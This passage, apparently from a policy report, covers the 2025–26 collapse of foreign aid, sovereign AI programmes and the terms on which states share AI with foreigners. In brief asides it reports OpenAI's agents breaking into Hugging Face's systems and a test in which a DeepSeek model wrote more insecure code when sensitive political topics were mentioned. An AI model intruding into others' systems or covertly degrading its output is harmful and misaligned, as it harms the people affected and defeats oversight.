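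Congress restored much of the health money for 2026. It refused the administration's request to abolish USAID and approved $9.4 billion for global health in a spending law that Trump signed. But *“A Huge Grab of Power”* (Barry-Jester, 2026) found that by June officials had made little or no effort to spend $524 million for family planning, $165 million for nutrition and $109 million for neglected tropical diseases. The White House budget office had labelled other health and humanitarian money "unallocated", so nobody could spend it without the office's approval. Cerin Lindgrensavage, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Barry-Jester that Congress is supposed to prevail under the law, but that the president was prevailing.

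Family planning is the clearest case. The United States had given almost $600 million a year for it since 2012 but gave $24 million in 2025, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Global Family Planning Fell 43% in 2025*. The new Democratic majority in Congress could try to get the 2026 money spent, but it will face the same problem of who can make a president spend it.

### Health aid as a bargain

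Agreements with individual governments have replaced USAID's health programmes. The State Department published its America First Global Health Strategy in September 2025, with the aim of making America "safer, stronger, and more prosperous". According to KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), the United States signs five-year agreements under the strategy, covering 2026 to 2030. American funding shrinks over that period, and the recipient government promises to spend more of its own money.

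By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed bilateral health agreements, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. The agreements with published totals came to at least $26.7 billion, about 40% of it from the recipients. Malawi's is worth $936 million. Pigott (2026) announced it in *Driving Progress On The America First Global Health Strategy*, a State Department release, saying that the new model "prioritizes the protection of the American people from infectious disease threats". The department was defending the spending by its return, which is *R* in the earlier inequality.

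The agreements provide less money than the funding they replace. KFF's *Analysis of U.S. and Global Fund Funding Reductions in MOU Countries* (2026) estimates that American health funding in 29 of these countries will fall by 29%, from $11.3 billion in 2024–26 to $8 billion in 2027–29. Senegal loses 82%, and Malawi loses $252 million. The Center for Global Development puts the average country's cut at 58%. It compares the agreements with what the United States committed in 2024, whereas KFF compares them with the amounts planned for 2024–26 before any cuts. KFF also leaves out 2030, when the United States plans to cut another $2 billion. The Center's average gives small countries, such as Eswatini, as much weight as Nigeria.

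Some of the bargaining had little to do with health. Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* raises concerns that American negotiators used health aid to obtain natural resources and sensitive health data. The State Department posted five of the agreements in March 2026 and took them down days later. The *New York Times* had already reported that the department was tying a $1 billion health package for Zambia to access to the country's minerals. This resembles the trade that selectorate theory describes, except that patients stand to lose if Zambia's leaders refuse.

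The lenacapavir programme is an exception. Lenacapavir is a twice-yearly injection that prevents nearly all HIV infections. In April 2026 the State Department raised the number of people it planned to reach with the drug by 2028 from 2 million to 3 million. Think Global Health found that only half of the 24 countries due to receive it by the end of 2026 had signed an agreement, and Zimbabwe was already using it after its negotiations had broken down. So the administration that closed USAID was still giving a new drug to foreigners whose governments had promised nothing in return. But the programme was also cheap and popular, and it showcased an American company.

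### Britain, Germany and France

Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, told Parliament on 25 February 2025 that Britain would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 and use the money to raise defence spending to 2.5% of GDP. He cited the threat from Russia and said he was not happy to make the announcement. Eight months earlier, his party's manifesto had promised to return aid to 0.7% when the public finances allowed. The development minister, Anneliese Dodds, resigned. She supported the defence increase but thought other budgets and taxes should share the cost.

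The parties that formed Germany's coalition government in spring 2025 agreed to lower aid as a share of national income because, they said, they needed to consolidate public spending. Weeks earlier, the German parliament had exempted most defence spending from the constitutional limit on borrowing, so Germany did not have to cut aid to pay for weapons. France cut its 2025 aid budget by about €2 billion to reduce its deficit, which had reached 5.8% of GDP in 2024.

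Starmer argued that money had become more valuable at home, which is different from caring less about foreigners. But Britain could have funded defence by raising taxes, borrowing, or cutting something its own citizens use, and it chose to cut aid to foreigners instead. Denmark, Norway and Sweden were in the same position, closer to Russia than Britain is and rearming fast, but all three increased their aid in 2025.

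### How far aid fell

Donor governments gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to the OECD's preliminary figures. After adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, this was 23.1% less than in 2024, the largest annual fall on record. American aid fell by 56.9% to $29.0 billion, or roughly 0.1% of American national income. This cut accounted for three-quarters of the total fall. Aid from the other donors combined fell by between 8% and 9%.

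Twenty-six of the committee's 34 members gave less than the year before, even though GDP across the donor countries grew by 1.7%. German aid fell by 17.4%, French by 10.9%, British by 10.8% and Japanese by 5.6%. It was the first time that the five largest donors had all cut aid in the same year.

The eight members that gave more were Denmark, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Italy's increase was only 0.03%, and part of Spain's 10.7% increase went on refugees inside Spain. Across all donors, spending on refugees at home made up 13.2% of aid. MiGAZIN's *AidWatch* (2026) reports a complaint by Concord, a network of European aid charities, that Germany and others inflate their aid figures by including such spending.

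Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, more than any country had ever received in one year and more than the $29.2 billion that went to all of sub-Saharan Africa. The comparison depends on how we count loans. Ukraine's total includes $34.6 billion from EU institutions, of which $20.4 billion was loans that the EU expects to recover from earnings on frozen Russian assets. The OECD values the gift contained in these loans at only $2.4 billion. If we count only that part of the loans, Ukraine's total drops to about $27 billion, slightly less than sub-Saharan Africa's. The African total would shrink a little too, since it also includes loans. Even then, a European country of fewer than 40 million people received about as much as a region of more than 1.2 billion.

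The OECD expects aid to keep falling. In April 2026 it projected a further drop of 5.8% for the year, and by June it had raised this to 6.9%. It also expected aid in 2028 to be 9.9% below its 2025 level, at 0.21% of donors' income. If every donor kept giving the same share of its income as in 2025, aid would grow by 4.4% over those years. The projections could be too optimistic, because the OECD assumes that governments with no published plans will keep giving the same share. A year earlier, the OECD also underestimated the fall in 2025.

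Final aid figures for 2025 are due in December 2026. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) still used the preliminary total on 26 November. The final figures may change which country ranks as the largest donor, since Germany overtook the United States by only $135 million in the preliminary data.

### How many people will die

Researchers have produced very different forecasts of the deaths these cuts will cause. The ranges in brackets are 95% uncertainty intervals.

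| Aid covered | Assumed cut | Extra deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything USAID funded | 83% in 2025, then all of it | 14.1 million by 2030 (8.5 to 19.7 million) |
| All donors, mild case | Recent decline continues | 9.4 million by 2030 (6.2 to 12.6 million) |
| All donors, severe case | Much deeper cuts | 22.6 million by 2030 (16.3 to 29.3 million) |
| Five USAID programmes | Partial, with some funding restored | 483,000 to 1.14 million in one year |

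The 14.1 million figure, from the summer of 2025, is the most quoted. It comes from researchers who used data on 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 to compare each country's death rate in years when it received more USAID money with its rate in years when it received less. They adjusted for income, schooling, clean water, doctors and similar factors. Death rates were about 15% lower when USAID gave at least $7.10 a person than when it gave less than $2, and the researchers inferred that the agency had prevented 91.8 million deaths. They then projected future deaths without the funding, assuming the same relationship would hold.

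*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), in *The Lancet Global Health*, also combines a look back with a forecast, but its severe case is higher because it covers aid from every donor. The OECD expects the decline in aid to slow after 2026, so the mild case is probably more relevant.

The magazine Asterisk instead commissioned separate forecasts for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis, severe malnutrition, and water and sanitation, and added them up. Each forecaster started from what a programme does, such as supplying drugs to a certain number of patients, and estimated how many people would die without it. HIV accounts for more than half of the total. The forecasters left out everything else USAID did, including schools and farming, and allowed for restored funding and other donors stepping in.

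Without those allowances, Bruce Tsai's forecast of 43,000 to 90,000 malaria deaths in the first year would have been about 130,000 to 270,000. One reader argued that even the published numbers were far too high, because most of the predicted deaths from HIV and malaria depended on shortages of medicine, and funding for medicine had since returned. The magazine's five-year range of 1.48 to 6.24 million deaths is less reliable. The low ends of the five forecasts, as listed, add up to about 2.5 million rather than 1.48 million.

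There are good reasons to doubt the 14.1 million. The first is that it describes a total shutdown of American aid from 2026, which did not happen. The regression behind it has problems too:

- It doesn't adjust for other donors. When USAID expanded in a country, the Global Fund, Gavi and other American agencies often did so as well, and the regression may credit USAID with their results.
- It attributes 25.5 million prevented HIV deaths to USAID alone. UNAIDS, the UN's HIV agency, estimated that HIV drugs from all sources prevented about 21 million deaths between 1996 and 2022, though preventing infections also saved lives.

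The researchers checked whether USAID money was associated with fewer deaths from injuries, which it should hardly affect, and found no clear link. This supports their general result that the money saved a great many lives, which is very likely right, but there is good reason to doubt the size of their estimate.

Nobody has yet counted the deaths, because most African countries record only a minority of deaths as they happen and researchers rely on household surveys done every few years. USAID paid for the most important of these, the Demographic and Health Surveys, and cancelled them in February 2025. In addition, people who lose HIV treatment may live for several years before they die.

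Nearly 2,000 HIV clinics closed worldwide, and the number of children on HIV treatment with PEPFAR's support fell by about 15% between 2024 and 2025, according to studies from the July 2026 AIDS conference cited by Think Global Health. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation estimated, also using a model, that deaths of children under five had risen by about 200,000 that year, to 4.8 million, the first increase this century. Even if deaths would otherwise have fallen by another 100,000, that makes 300,000 extra deaths, less than half of the 690,000 child deaths that the 14.1 million forecast implies for 2025. Hundreds of thousands of extra deaths in the first year seems a fair estimate on present evidence, and the total by 2030 depends heavily on whether governments keep paying for medicines.

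### Did voters ask for this?

The cuts seem to reflect public opinion. In a KFF poll in February 2025, 58% of Americans said the US spent too much on foreign aid. Asterisk notes that aid has long been among the least popular kinds of government spending. In Britain, YouGov found a clear majority in favour of cutting aid to pay for defence. Politicians could reasonably expect voters to accept the cuts.

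But Americans overestimated how much the country spends on aid. On average, people in the KFF poll thought that aid took 26% of federal spending. When the pollsters told them that the true figure was about 1%, the share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34%. Opinion also depends on what the aid is for. Pew Research Center found in March 2025 that large majorities supported some of the kinds of aid that the freeze interrupted first: 83% of Americans wanted the United States to provide medicine to people in developing countries, and 78% wanted it to provide food and clothing.

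Voter opinion also cannot by itself explain why aid collapsed in one particular year, because that opinion has hardly changed. Americans have overestimated the aid budget, and called it too large, in polls since the 1990s. Congress kept funding aid throughout that period, and more than doubled it after 2000.

The change in 2025 was that Donald Trump became president again and was willing to do more without Congress. He had said little about USAID during his campaign. Even Project 2025, a plan conservative groups had written for the next Republican president, proposed to shrink and reform the agency rather than close it. When Congress voted on the matter for 2026, with Republican majorities in both chambers, it refused to abolish the agency.

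Voters did little to deter the aid cuts, because they did not mind them very much. Republican voters, whose support Trump needed, were more hostile to aid than Democrats, and few people in either party choose a candidate based on aid. A president who stopped pensions for 90 days would have faced angry citizens in every district. Stopping HIV treatment in Malawi upset mainly the people receiving or providing it, most of whom could not vote in the United States. A leader can therefore do much less for foreigners than his own voters want.

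### Why the commitments did not hold

Donors had made many promises to give aid, but almost none could be enforced. Neither the UN target nor Britain's 2015 law could force a government to pay. Under a 2021 law, France was to strive to give 0.7% of national income in 2025, but it gave far less that year and cut its aid budget. The OECD compares donors' figures but has no power over donors, and in April 2026 an official could "only plead" with them in a press release to reverse the trend (OECD, 2026).

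American aid had much stronger protection. Congress had passed laws that set aside specific sums for specific purposes, and the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. Enforcing those laws still took a plaintiff with a right to sue, a court willing to act before the money expired, and officials willing to carry out the order. Patients in Malawi were not parties to any of these cases. The organizations that sued for them did better when they sought payment for work they had already done than when they sought the future spending on which the patients depended.

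Money from multi-year pledges held up better than money decided each year. Core support for the UN's agencies, which many governments set annually, fell by 27.0% in 2025, the largest fall on record. Support for the World Bank rose by 6.4%, and for the regional development banks by 11.9%, because donors were still paying instalments on earlier pledges. This protection is temporary, and the OECD projects that support for both the World Bank and the regional banks will fall in 2026, but the pledges gave recipients a year or more to prepare.

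### Withdrawing access to AI

The end of USAID is better evidence of how fast a government can withdraw support from foreigners than of how much AI it would share. A president who dislikes aid may still welcome sales of American AI to foreign hospitals. The administration that closed USAID also continued military financing for Israel and Egypt, signed dozens of health agreements and expanded access to a new HIV drug. It preferred deals it could negotiate country by country and present as good for Americans, and it might well offer AI on similar terms.

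Withdrawal would be quicker with AI than it was with aid. Stopping USAID's programmes took weeks because it meant sending orders to thousands of contractors and putting thousands of employees on leave, and some of them sued in the meantime. A government that controls access to a model through a company's servers could cut off a country in an afternoon with very few people. A judge might later rule that the government had acted unlawfully, as judges did in 2025, but by then a clinic that relied on the model would have had to manage without it.

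Better AI could have prevented some of the harm in 2025. When Rubio had exempted a programme but the payment system failed to fund it, a capable AI that carried out his instructions would have kept its clinic open, but it would also have cancelled the other 5,200 contracts.

Foreigners also could not count on another supplier. When American aid collapsed, the four next-largest donors cut theirs in the same year, and nobody filled the gap. Far fewer countries can supply a frontier model than can give money. A clinic would be safer with an open-weight model on its own computer, because no foreign government could switch it off. During the freeze, even medicine that had already reached African clinics lacked this protection, because American contractors held it and had orders to stop work.

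## Sovereign AI programmes and whom they serve, 2023 to 2026

A clinic can run a model on its own computer only if someone has published one that works well enough in its patients' language. Since 2023, many governments have decided not to leave publishing such models to foreign companies. They are trying to bring models, chips or data centres under their own jurisdiction through sovereign AI programmes, mainly so that their citizens don't have to rely on another country's goodwill. Foreigners can use some of the results, although few of these governments set out to serve them.

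### Why governments started building AI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments saw how quickly their citizens could come to rely on a technology that a few American companies controlled. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, spent much of the next two years telling governments that every country should produce its own AI. This would help Nvidia sell chips, but governments also had their own reasons to consider it.

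One reason was language. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) points out that AI systems work markedly worse in Arabic, Thai and Punjabi because English dominates the training data. Companies have little reason to fix this for people who can't pay much.

Governments also worried that the United States might cut off their access to AI. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on AI chip exports that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy more or less freely, about 25 adversaries could buy almost nothing, and everyone else, including India, Switzerland and Singapore, faced a cap. The Trump administration announced that May that it would drop the rule. In June 2026 its order restricting foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 strengthened advocates' case for sovereign AI.

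In Frazier's terms, a country has strong AI sovereignty when everything its AI depends on is domestic, and weak AI sovereignty when trusted allies control some of it. No country has strong sovereignty by this definition, since even American laboratories use chips made in Taiwan. Governments therefore choose which parts to control, and their choices differ. In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry dropped the internet company Naver from its national model project because Naver's model reused a component of Qwen, a Chinese model. Two months earlier, Singapore had released a version of its national model built on Qwen.

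Computing gets the largest share of the money. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees for five years. About 44% of this was for computing, 19% for building models, another 19% for financing start-ups, and 0.2% for safety. By late 2025 the mission was offering Indian companies, researchers and students the use of about 38,000 AI chips for less than a dollar an hour each.

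### The programmes compared

The table summarizes what governments announced when they set up each programme, with a few later additions.

| Programme | Money | Stated beneficiaries | Languages | Open weights? | Can foreigners use the computing? | Budget line for poorer countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years | Indian start-ups, researchers, students, public services | Main Indian languages | Some models | Subsidy is for Indian users | None |
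| EU: AI gigafactories | €20 billion planned | European companies and scientists | None specified | Up to each user | Mainly for EU and associated countries | None |
| Britain: Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | British AI companies | None specified | Up to each company | Aimed at British users | None; separate aid programme |
| South Korea: national model project | About 530 billion won ($380 million) | Korean citizens and industry | Korean first | Mostly | Reserved for the chosen teams | None |
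| UAE: Falcon models, state-backed data centres | No single budget | National economy, foreign customers | Arabic, English and others | Many models | Yes, if they pay and US chip licences allow | None; separate $1 billion pledge |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | No full public budget | National economy, Arabic speakers, foreign customers | Arabic first | Some models | Yes, on the same terms | None at launch |
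| Switzerland: Apertus | 20 million francs over four years, plus supercomputer time | Researchers, public bodies, companies | More than 1,000 | Yes, with data and code | Mainly for Swiss academics | None |
| Singapore: SEA-LION | S$70 million | Singapore and its region | About a dozen, mostly South-East Asian | Yes | No general scheme | None |
| China: state AI funds and subsidies | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in one fund | Chinese industry | Chinese, English and others | Many, from private firms | Through commercial cloud services | None; separate training offers |

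Foreigners get much more access to these governments' models than to their computing. Most of the governments let anyone download at least some of the models they fund, but only the Gulf states and China set out to sell foreigners much computing. The earlier inequality predicts this for a government with a low welfare weight on foreigners, because copies of a model cost little to share, unlike chips.

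The open weights are weak evidence of how the same governments would treat a frontier model. Publishing a model that trails the best American ones by a year or more reveals few secrets and attracts attention and users. Outside China, none of these governments has yet had to decide whether to share a model that would give it a real advantage over others.

The documents have other limits. Several of the sums are upper limits or hoped-for totals, particularly the EU's, which depends on private investors and member states as well as the EU budget. Governments rarely publish which countries a model's users live in, and download counts do not show whether anyone found the model useful. Military and intelligence agencies also pay for AI out of other budgets, which are often secret, so the table makes states' AI spending look more civilian than it is.

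### Apertus and SEA-LION

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the AI model Apertus in September 2025. They trained it with public money, using more than 10 million hours of AI chip time, according to CyberInsider. At rental prices of $2 to $3 an hour, this would cost $20 million to $30 million. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the model, including for profit. The developers also published the training data and code, which most companies keep private.

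Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and 40% of the data was not English, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *About Apertus*. That is a high share for the field, but most of the languages still have very little data. Dividing the 6 trillion non-English tokens equally among 1,000 languages would give each 6 billion, compared with 9 trillion for English, and widely used languages such as German get far more than an equal share, which leaves less for the rest. A nurse in Malawi who asks a question in Chichewa should expect worse answers than one who asks in English.

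Nearly all the early uses that EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes are Swiss. The canton of Ticino uses the Apertus model to translate sensitive government documents, and a Basel news site uses it to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament. EPFL researchers also used it for a medical model, which could be more useful abroad than these. One of the project's leaders says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

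The supercomputing centre is launching a service that runs Apertus 1.5 for its own users and Swiss academics. People elsewhere can run the first version themselves or use it through a separate public service, which Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes as open to everyone. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, runs on a good laptop, and the developers have since added 16 compact models for cheaper hardware. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, needs far more memory than most clinics' computers have.

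SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a set of language models funded by Singapore, is the clearer case of a government paying for something that foreigners need more than its own citizens do. Singapore announced S$70 million for the work in December 2023. Most Singaporeans speak English, Mandarin, Malay or Tamil, but the models also cover Thai, Vietnamese, Burmese, Khmer and Lao, some of which are the languages of much poorer countries. According to its developers, South-East Asian languages made up 13% of the training data for the first SEA-LION, but only about 0.5% for Llama 2, then the leading open-weight model.

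Singapore gains from this too, since its companies do business across the region and it wants neighbouring countries to come to it for AI. Thais and Burmese are also well placed to benefit because similar work serves several countries at once. The Indonesian technology company GoTo used SEA-LION to build Sahabat-AI, a set of models for Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, but later ones adapt open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Adding languages to a good model costs far less than training one, but it also means that future versions of SEA-LION will fall behind if American and Chinese companies stop publishing their best models.

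### Why China gives models away

The most widely used free AI models are Chinese, although selectorate theory gives little reason to expect gifts to ordinary foreigners from a government without competitive elections. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Among large models, 81% of Chinese releases had licences that allow almost any use, compared with 29% of American ones.

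Private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make most of these models. The state supports them with subsidies and investment funds, and could forbid the releases. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", but in the same speech he also called for security and control (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

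China has also offered poorer countries training and a part in international cooperation on AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping countries build AI skills, and that September China promised ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned of an AI "monopoly". The proposal included research partnerships and sharing open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

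Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organization's purpose is AI development "for the benefit of all humanity". It is independent of the UN, and its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global (2026). Ten of the founders are African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Togo, Sudan, Tanzania and Vietnam, according to Fudan University (2026). Many of these countries have little AI industry and little influence over American decisions about AI. It is not yet known how much they will benefit from the organization, which is only a few months old.

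One explanation for the open weights is commercial. A company that trails the leaders and is short of chips cannot serve the world from its own computers, but it can win users by letting others run its models. Anyone with servers can then offer them, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. If this explanation is right, companies will close their models once they have something better to sell. Alibaba has already kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed.

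The strategic explanation is that China wants other countries to build on its technology and support it in international bodies. Free models also take customers from the American companies that Beijing sees as its main rivals. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that wants the United States to publish more models of its own, stresses the risks for users. It cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs or similar subjects made a DeepSeek model up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

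Chinese officials give a third explanation, that AI should be a public good and poorer countries should not have to wait for it. The permissive licences partly support this, because a purely strategic donor would want to keep more control. Foreigners benefit whatever the motive. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, safeguards on the leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack. Hugging Face finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers.

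The three explanations lead to different expectations about what China will do as its models improve, and some evidence emerged in 2026. The Straits Times reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The commerce ministry also asked companies about restricting foreigners' downloads of model weights, according to *China weighs blocking the West from its best AI* (Tanna, 2026). In October the government published draft export controls. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that they could cover models that took 10^26 calculations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten.

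The draft would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through apps and paid online services. China would keep the revenue and could cut users off, which fits the commercial and strategic explanations better than the public-good one. The controls also have an innocent reason, since anyone can use a powerful open-weight model for cyberattacks, and foreigners would be among the victims. The ministry says most AI technologies would still be eligible for export. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the supply without yet doing so. That risk is enough reason for a clinic abroad to download a copy of an open-weight model now.

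### American AI for partners

The United States usually offers to sell its AI to partners. President Trump ordered an AI exports programme in July 2025, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, has called it the country's "signature AI diplomacy initiative", according to New India Abroad. Groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, which American officials present to foreign buyers.

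Under the rules in the Federal Register (2026), at least 51% of the hardware, by value, should normally be American. Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind the model, or of the company that installs and supports it if the weights are open. No firm from a "country of concern", such as China, may take part. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for a package sold in its own country.

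A package qualifies only if the commerce secretary decides that it serves the American national interest. The case is generally stronger when demand is proven and American pressure could win a buyer who might otherwise choose technology from a country of concern. Helping the people who need it most is not among the criteria, though a poor country could still benefit from the programme if a Chinese company were bidding for the same contract.

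The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reported 78 applications to the programme. In November 2026 the department named the first 33 groups, which will get faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). (The administration now says "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.) Nineteen companies lead the groups, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). It is too early to know how many foreigners the programme will reach, and selection doesn't guarantee a company a licence or a sale.

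American officials also present these exports as a form of sovereignty. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told governments to aim for autonomy and fast adoption instead of complete self-sufficiency. He said that developing countries were falling behind and urged them to use AI in health care, education and farming. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists some help, including a new World Bank fund and Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills, but gives no amount for the fund.

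Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of the same policy. The United States and six allies founded it in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI needs. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). That statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, expresses a shared vision and a "desire to pursue" an approach to AI, but it doesn't oblige anyone to share a model.

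Partners offer things the United States wants. The Philippines has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial centre, starting with a hub in New Clark City. Philstar's *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that opponents say the development there could damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities. Kazakhstan offered critical minerals. By this logic, Washington may be more interested in Malawi's rare earth deposits than in the needs of Malawi's hospitals.

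Kazakhstan also joined China's new organization, which alarmed American officials. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories, warning that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives". The draft did not name China, according to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter or whether the wording would change. If the department sent it unchanged, a country that needed both Chinese open weights and American chips would face a difficult choice.

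Even members of Pax Silica cannot count on access to American AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that European governments signed up in June 2026 while the US administration was keeping the most capable American models from them. Singapore, a founding member, signed a further declaration on 15 November, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). News came the next day of a US rule that added Singapore and four other countries to those for which exports of advanced AI chips need a licence, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The rule was meant to stop restricted countries from using chips in data centres elsewhere, not to punish Singapore.

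Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, defends the group while listing the common criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The lack of binding terms makes joining easy, but it also means that a member that has given up land or minerals has no agreed right to an AI model in return.

### What donors have promised and paid

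Poor countries with nothing to trade depend more on aid. These are the largest or best-known pledges of help with AI, though not all of the money is for poor countries.

| Date | Who | Pledge | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others | £80 million, starting in Africa | Mostly grants |
| September 2024 | US State Department and eight American AI and technology companies | More than $100 million from the companies | Training, computing credits, grants |
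| February 2025 | Current AI, a partnership backed by France, foundations and companies | $400 million, with a target of $2.5 billion | Grants for public-interest AI in many countries |
| November 2025 | UAE | $1 billion for AI projects in Africa | Financing, partly through an export agency |
| January 2026 | Gates Foundation and OpenAI | $50 million for African clinics, starting in Rwanda | Money, technology and technical help |

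African governments also agreed in April 2025 to seek a $60 billion AI fund, but that was a fundraising target, not a donor's pledge. The UAE's pledge is the largest by a single government. Its Abu Dhabi Exports Office exists to help foreigners buy Emirati goods and services, so some of the money may work like the tied aid that donors tried to limit in the 1990s. African hospitals could still benefit, as they did from PEPFAR when it bought mostly American drugs.

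Donors' total spending on AI is hard to measure because the OECD's aid statistics have no separate category for it. If a donor buys an AI tool for a clinic, the purchase counts as health aid. Computing credits are even harder to value, because a company may price them at what it charges customers rather than what they cost to provide. But Britain and Canada's programme has paid for research laboratories and projects at African universities, and the Gates Foundation has supported centres for testing AI in health and farming in several African countries.

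The aid cuts ended part of this effort. USAID was a partner in the 2023 collaboration and had its own staff working on AI in poor countries until it closed. Its household health surveys were also lost, and developers need such data to build and check tools for African patients. The five pledges in the table total about $1.65 billion over several years, or roughly 3% of the fall in aid in 2025 alone. Since 2025, the problem in many clinics has been getting medicine, which an AI tool that helps nurses decide what to prescribe does not solve.

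### Protection or duplication?

Frazier makes the main case against sovereign AI. He argues that once governments treat AI as a matter of national power, they put it under security officials and large state-backed companies. Military uses then get most of the attention and money, while health care, climate science and poverty get what is left. Other countries do the same, and research that once crossed borders stays in national laboratories. Countries also each pay for similar models, and scarce engineers spend years catching up with existing ones.

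Events since he wrote in April 2025 support only part of this. Governments have come to see AI as a security matter, and China may soon restrict access to its models' weights. But he also expected open models to suffer as states took over, and Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea have since published models they funded. These programmes are mostly civilian, so his objection applies better to the United States and China, which have the most to gain militarily.

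He proposes that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5%, into independent endowments for health, education and climate work. He thinks voters would insist that even these endowments serve "domestic needs first". He also suggests agreements under which countries share AI unless they can give a security reason for refusing. Such agreements would help foreigners more, but states would have to give up some control, and the United States moved in the opposite direction in 2026.

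Helberg has criticised sovereign AI on different grounds, calling the push for home-grown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). He has American products to promote, but his criticism is partly valid for small countries. A government that spends its whole AI budget on a mediocre model may leave its schools and hospitals worse off than if it had rented a good one.

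Defenders answer that a government can use a rented model only while the owner allows it. Saif Khan, a former US Commerce Department official, told Axios that American restrictions would probably lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to governments, told Axios that governments were deciding to use American technology where possible and build alternatives for the rest. Cohere profits from this caution, but the events of June 2026 made the caution reasonable. A national model also gives a government something to fall back on in negotiations, even if the model is a year behind.

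Sovereign AI mainly protects countries that can afford it. The EU's planned gigafactory fund is larger than Malawi's annual economic output. Sovereign AI does little for Malawians unless a richer government publishes a model they can run and pays for work on their language, as Singapore did for its neighbours' languages. Poor countries could also pool their money, as African governments hope to do, because one good set of models for Swahili, Hausa and Amharic would serve several countries.

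Downloading a model avoids the risk of the provider cutting off access, but somebody else still trained it. If a clinic switches from an American service to a Chinese or Swiss model on its own computer, the answers are shaped by Chinese or Swiss developers' choices instead of American ones.

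## How a government's priorities enter an AI system, 2025 to 2026

A developer's choices are only one influence on how a model treats foreigners. When an American agency uses a model to read intercepted messages or sort visa applications, statutes limit what the agency may do, and its contract with the supplier may limit it further. The supplier's usage policy also forbids some uses. Officials write instructions for the task, and the model's training determines how it handles anything the instructions don't cover. Each of these five could give foreigners some protection. In late 2026, American law gave them a little, while contracts and usage policies gave them almost none. Outsiders could not easily check the effect of training, because the versions that governments used were not public.

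### What American law allows

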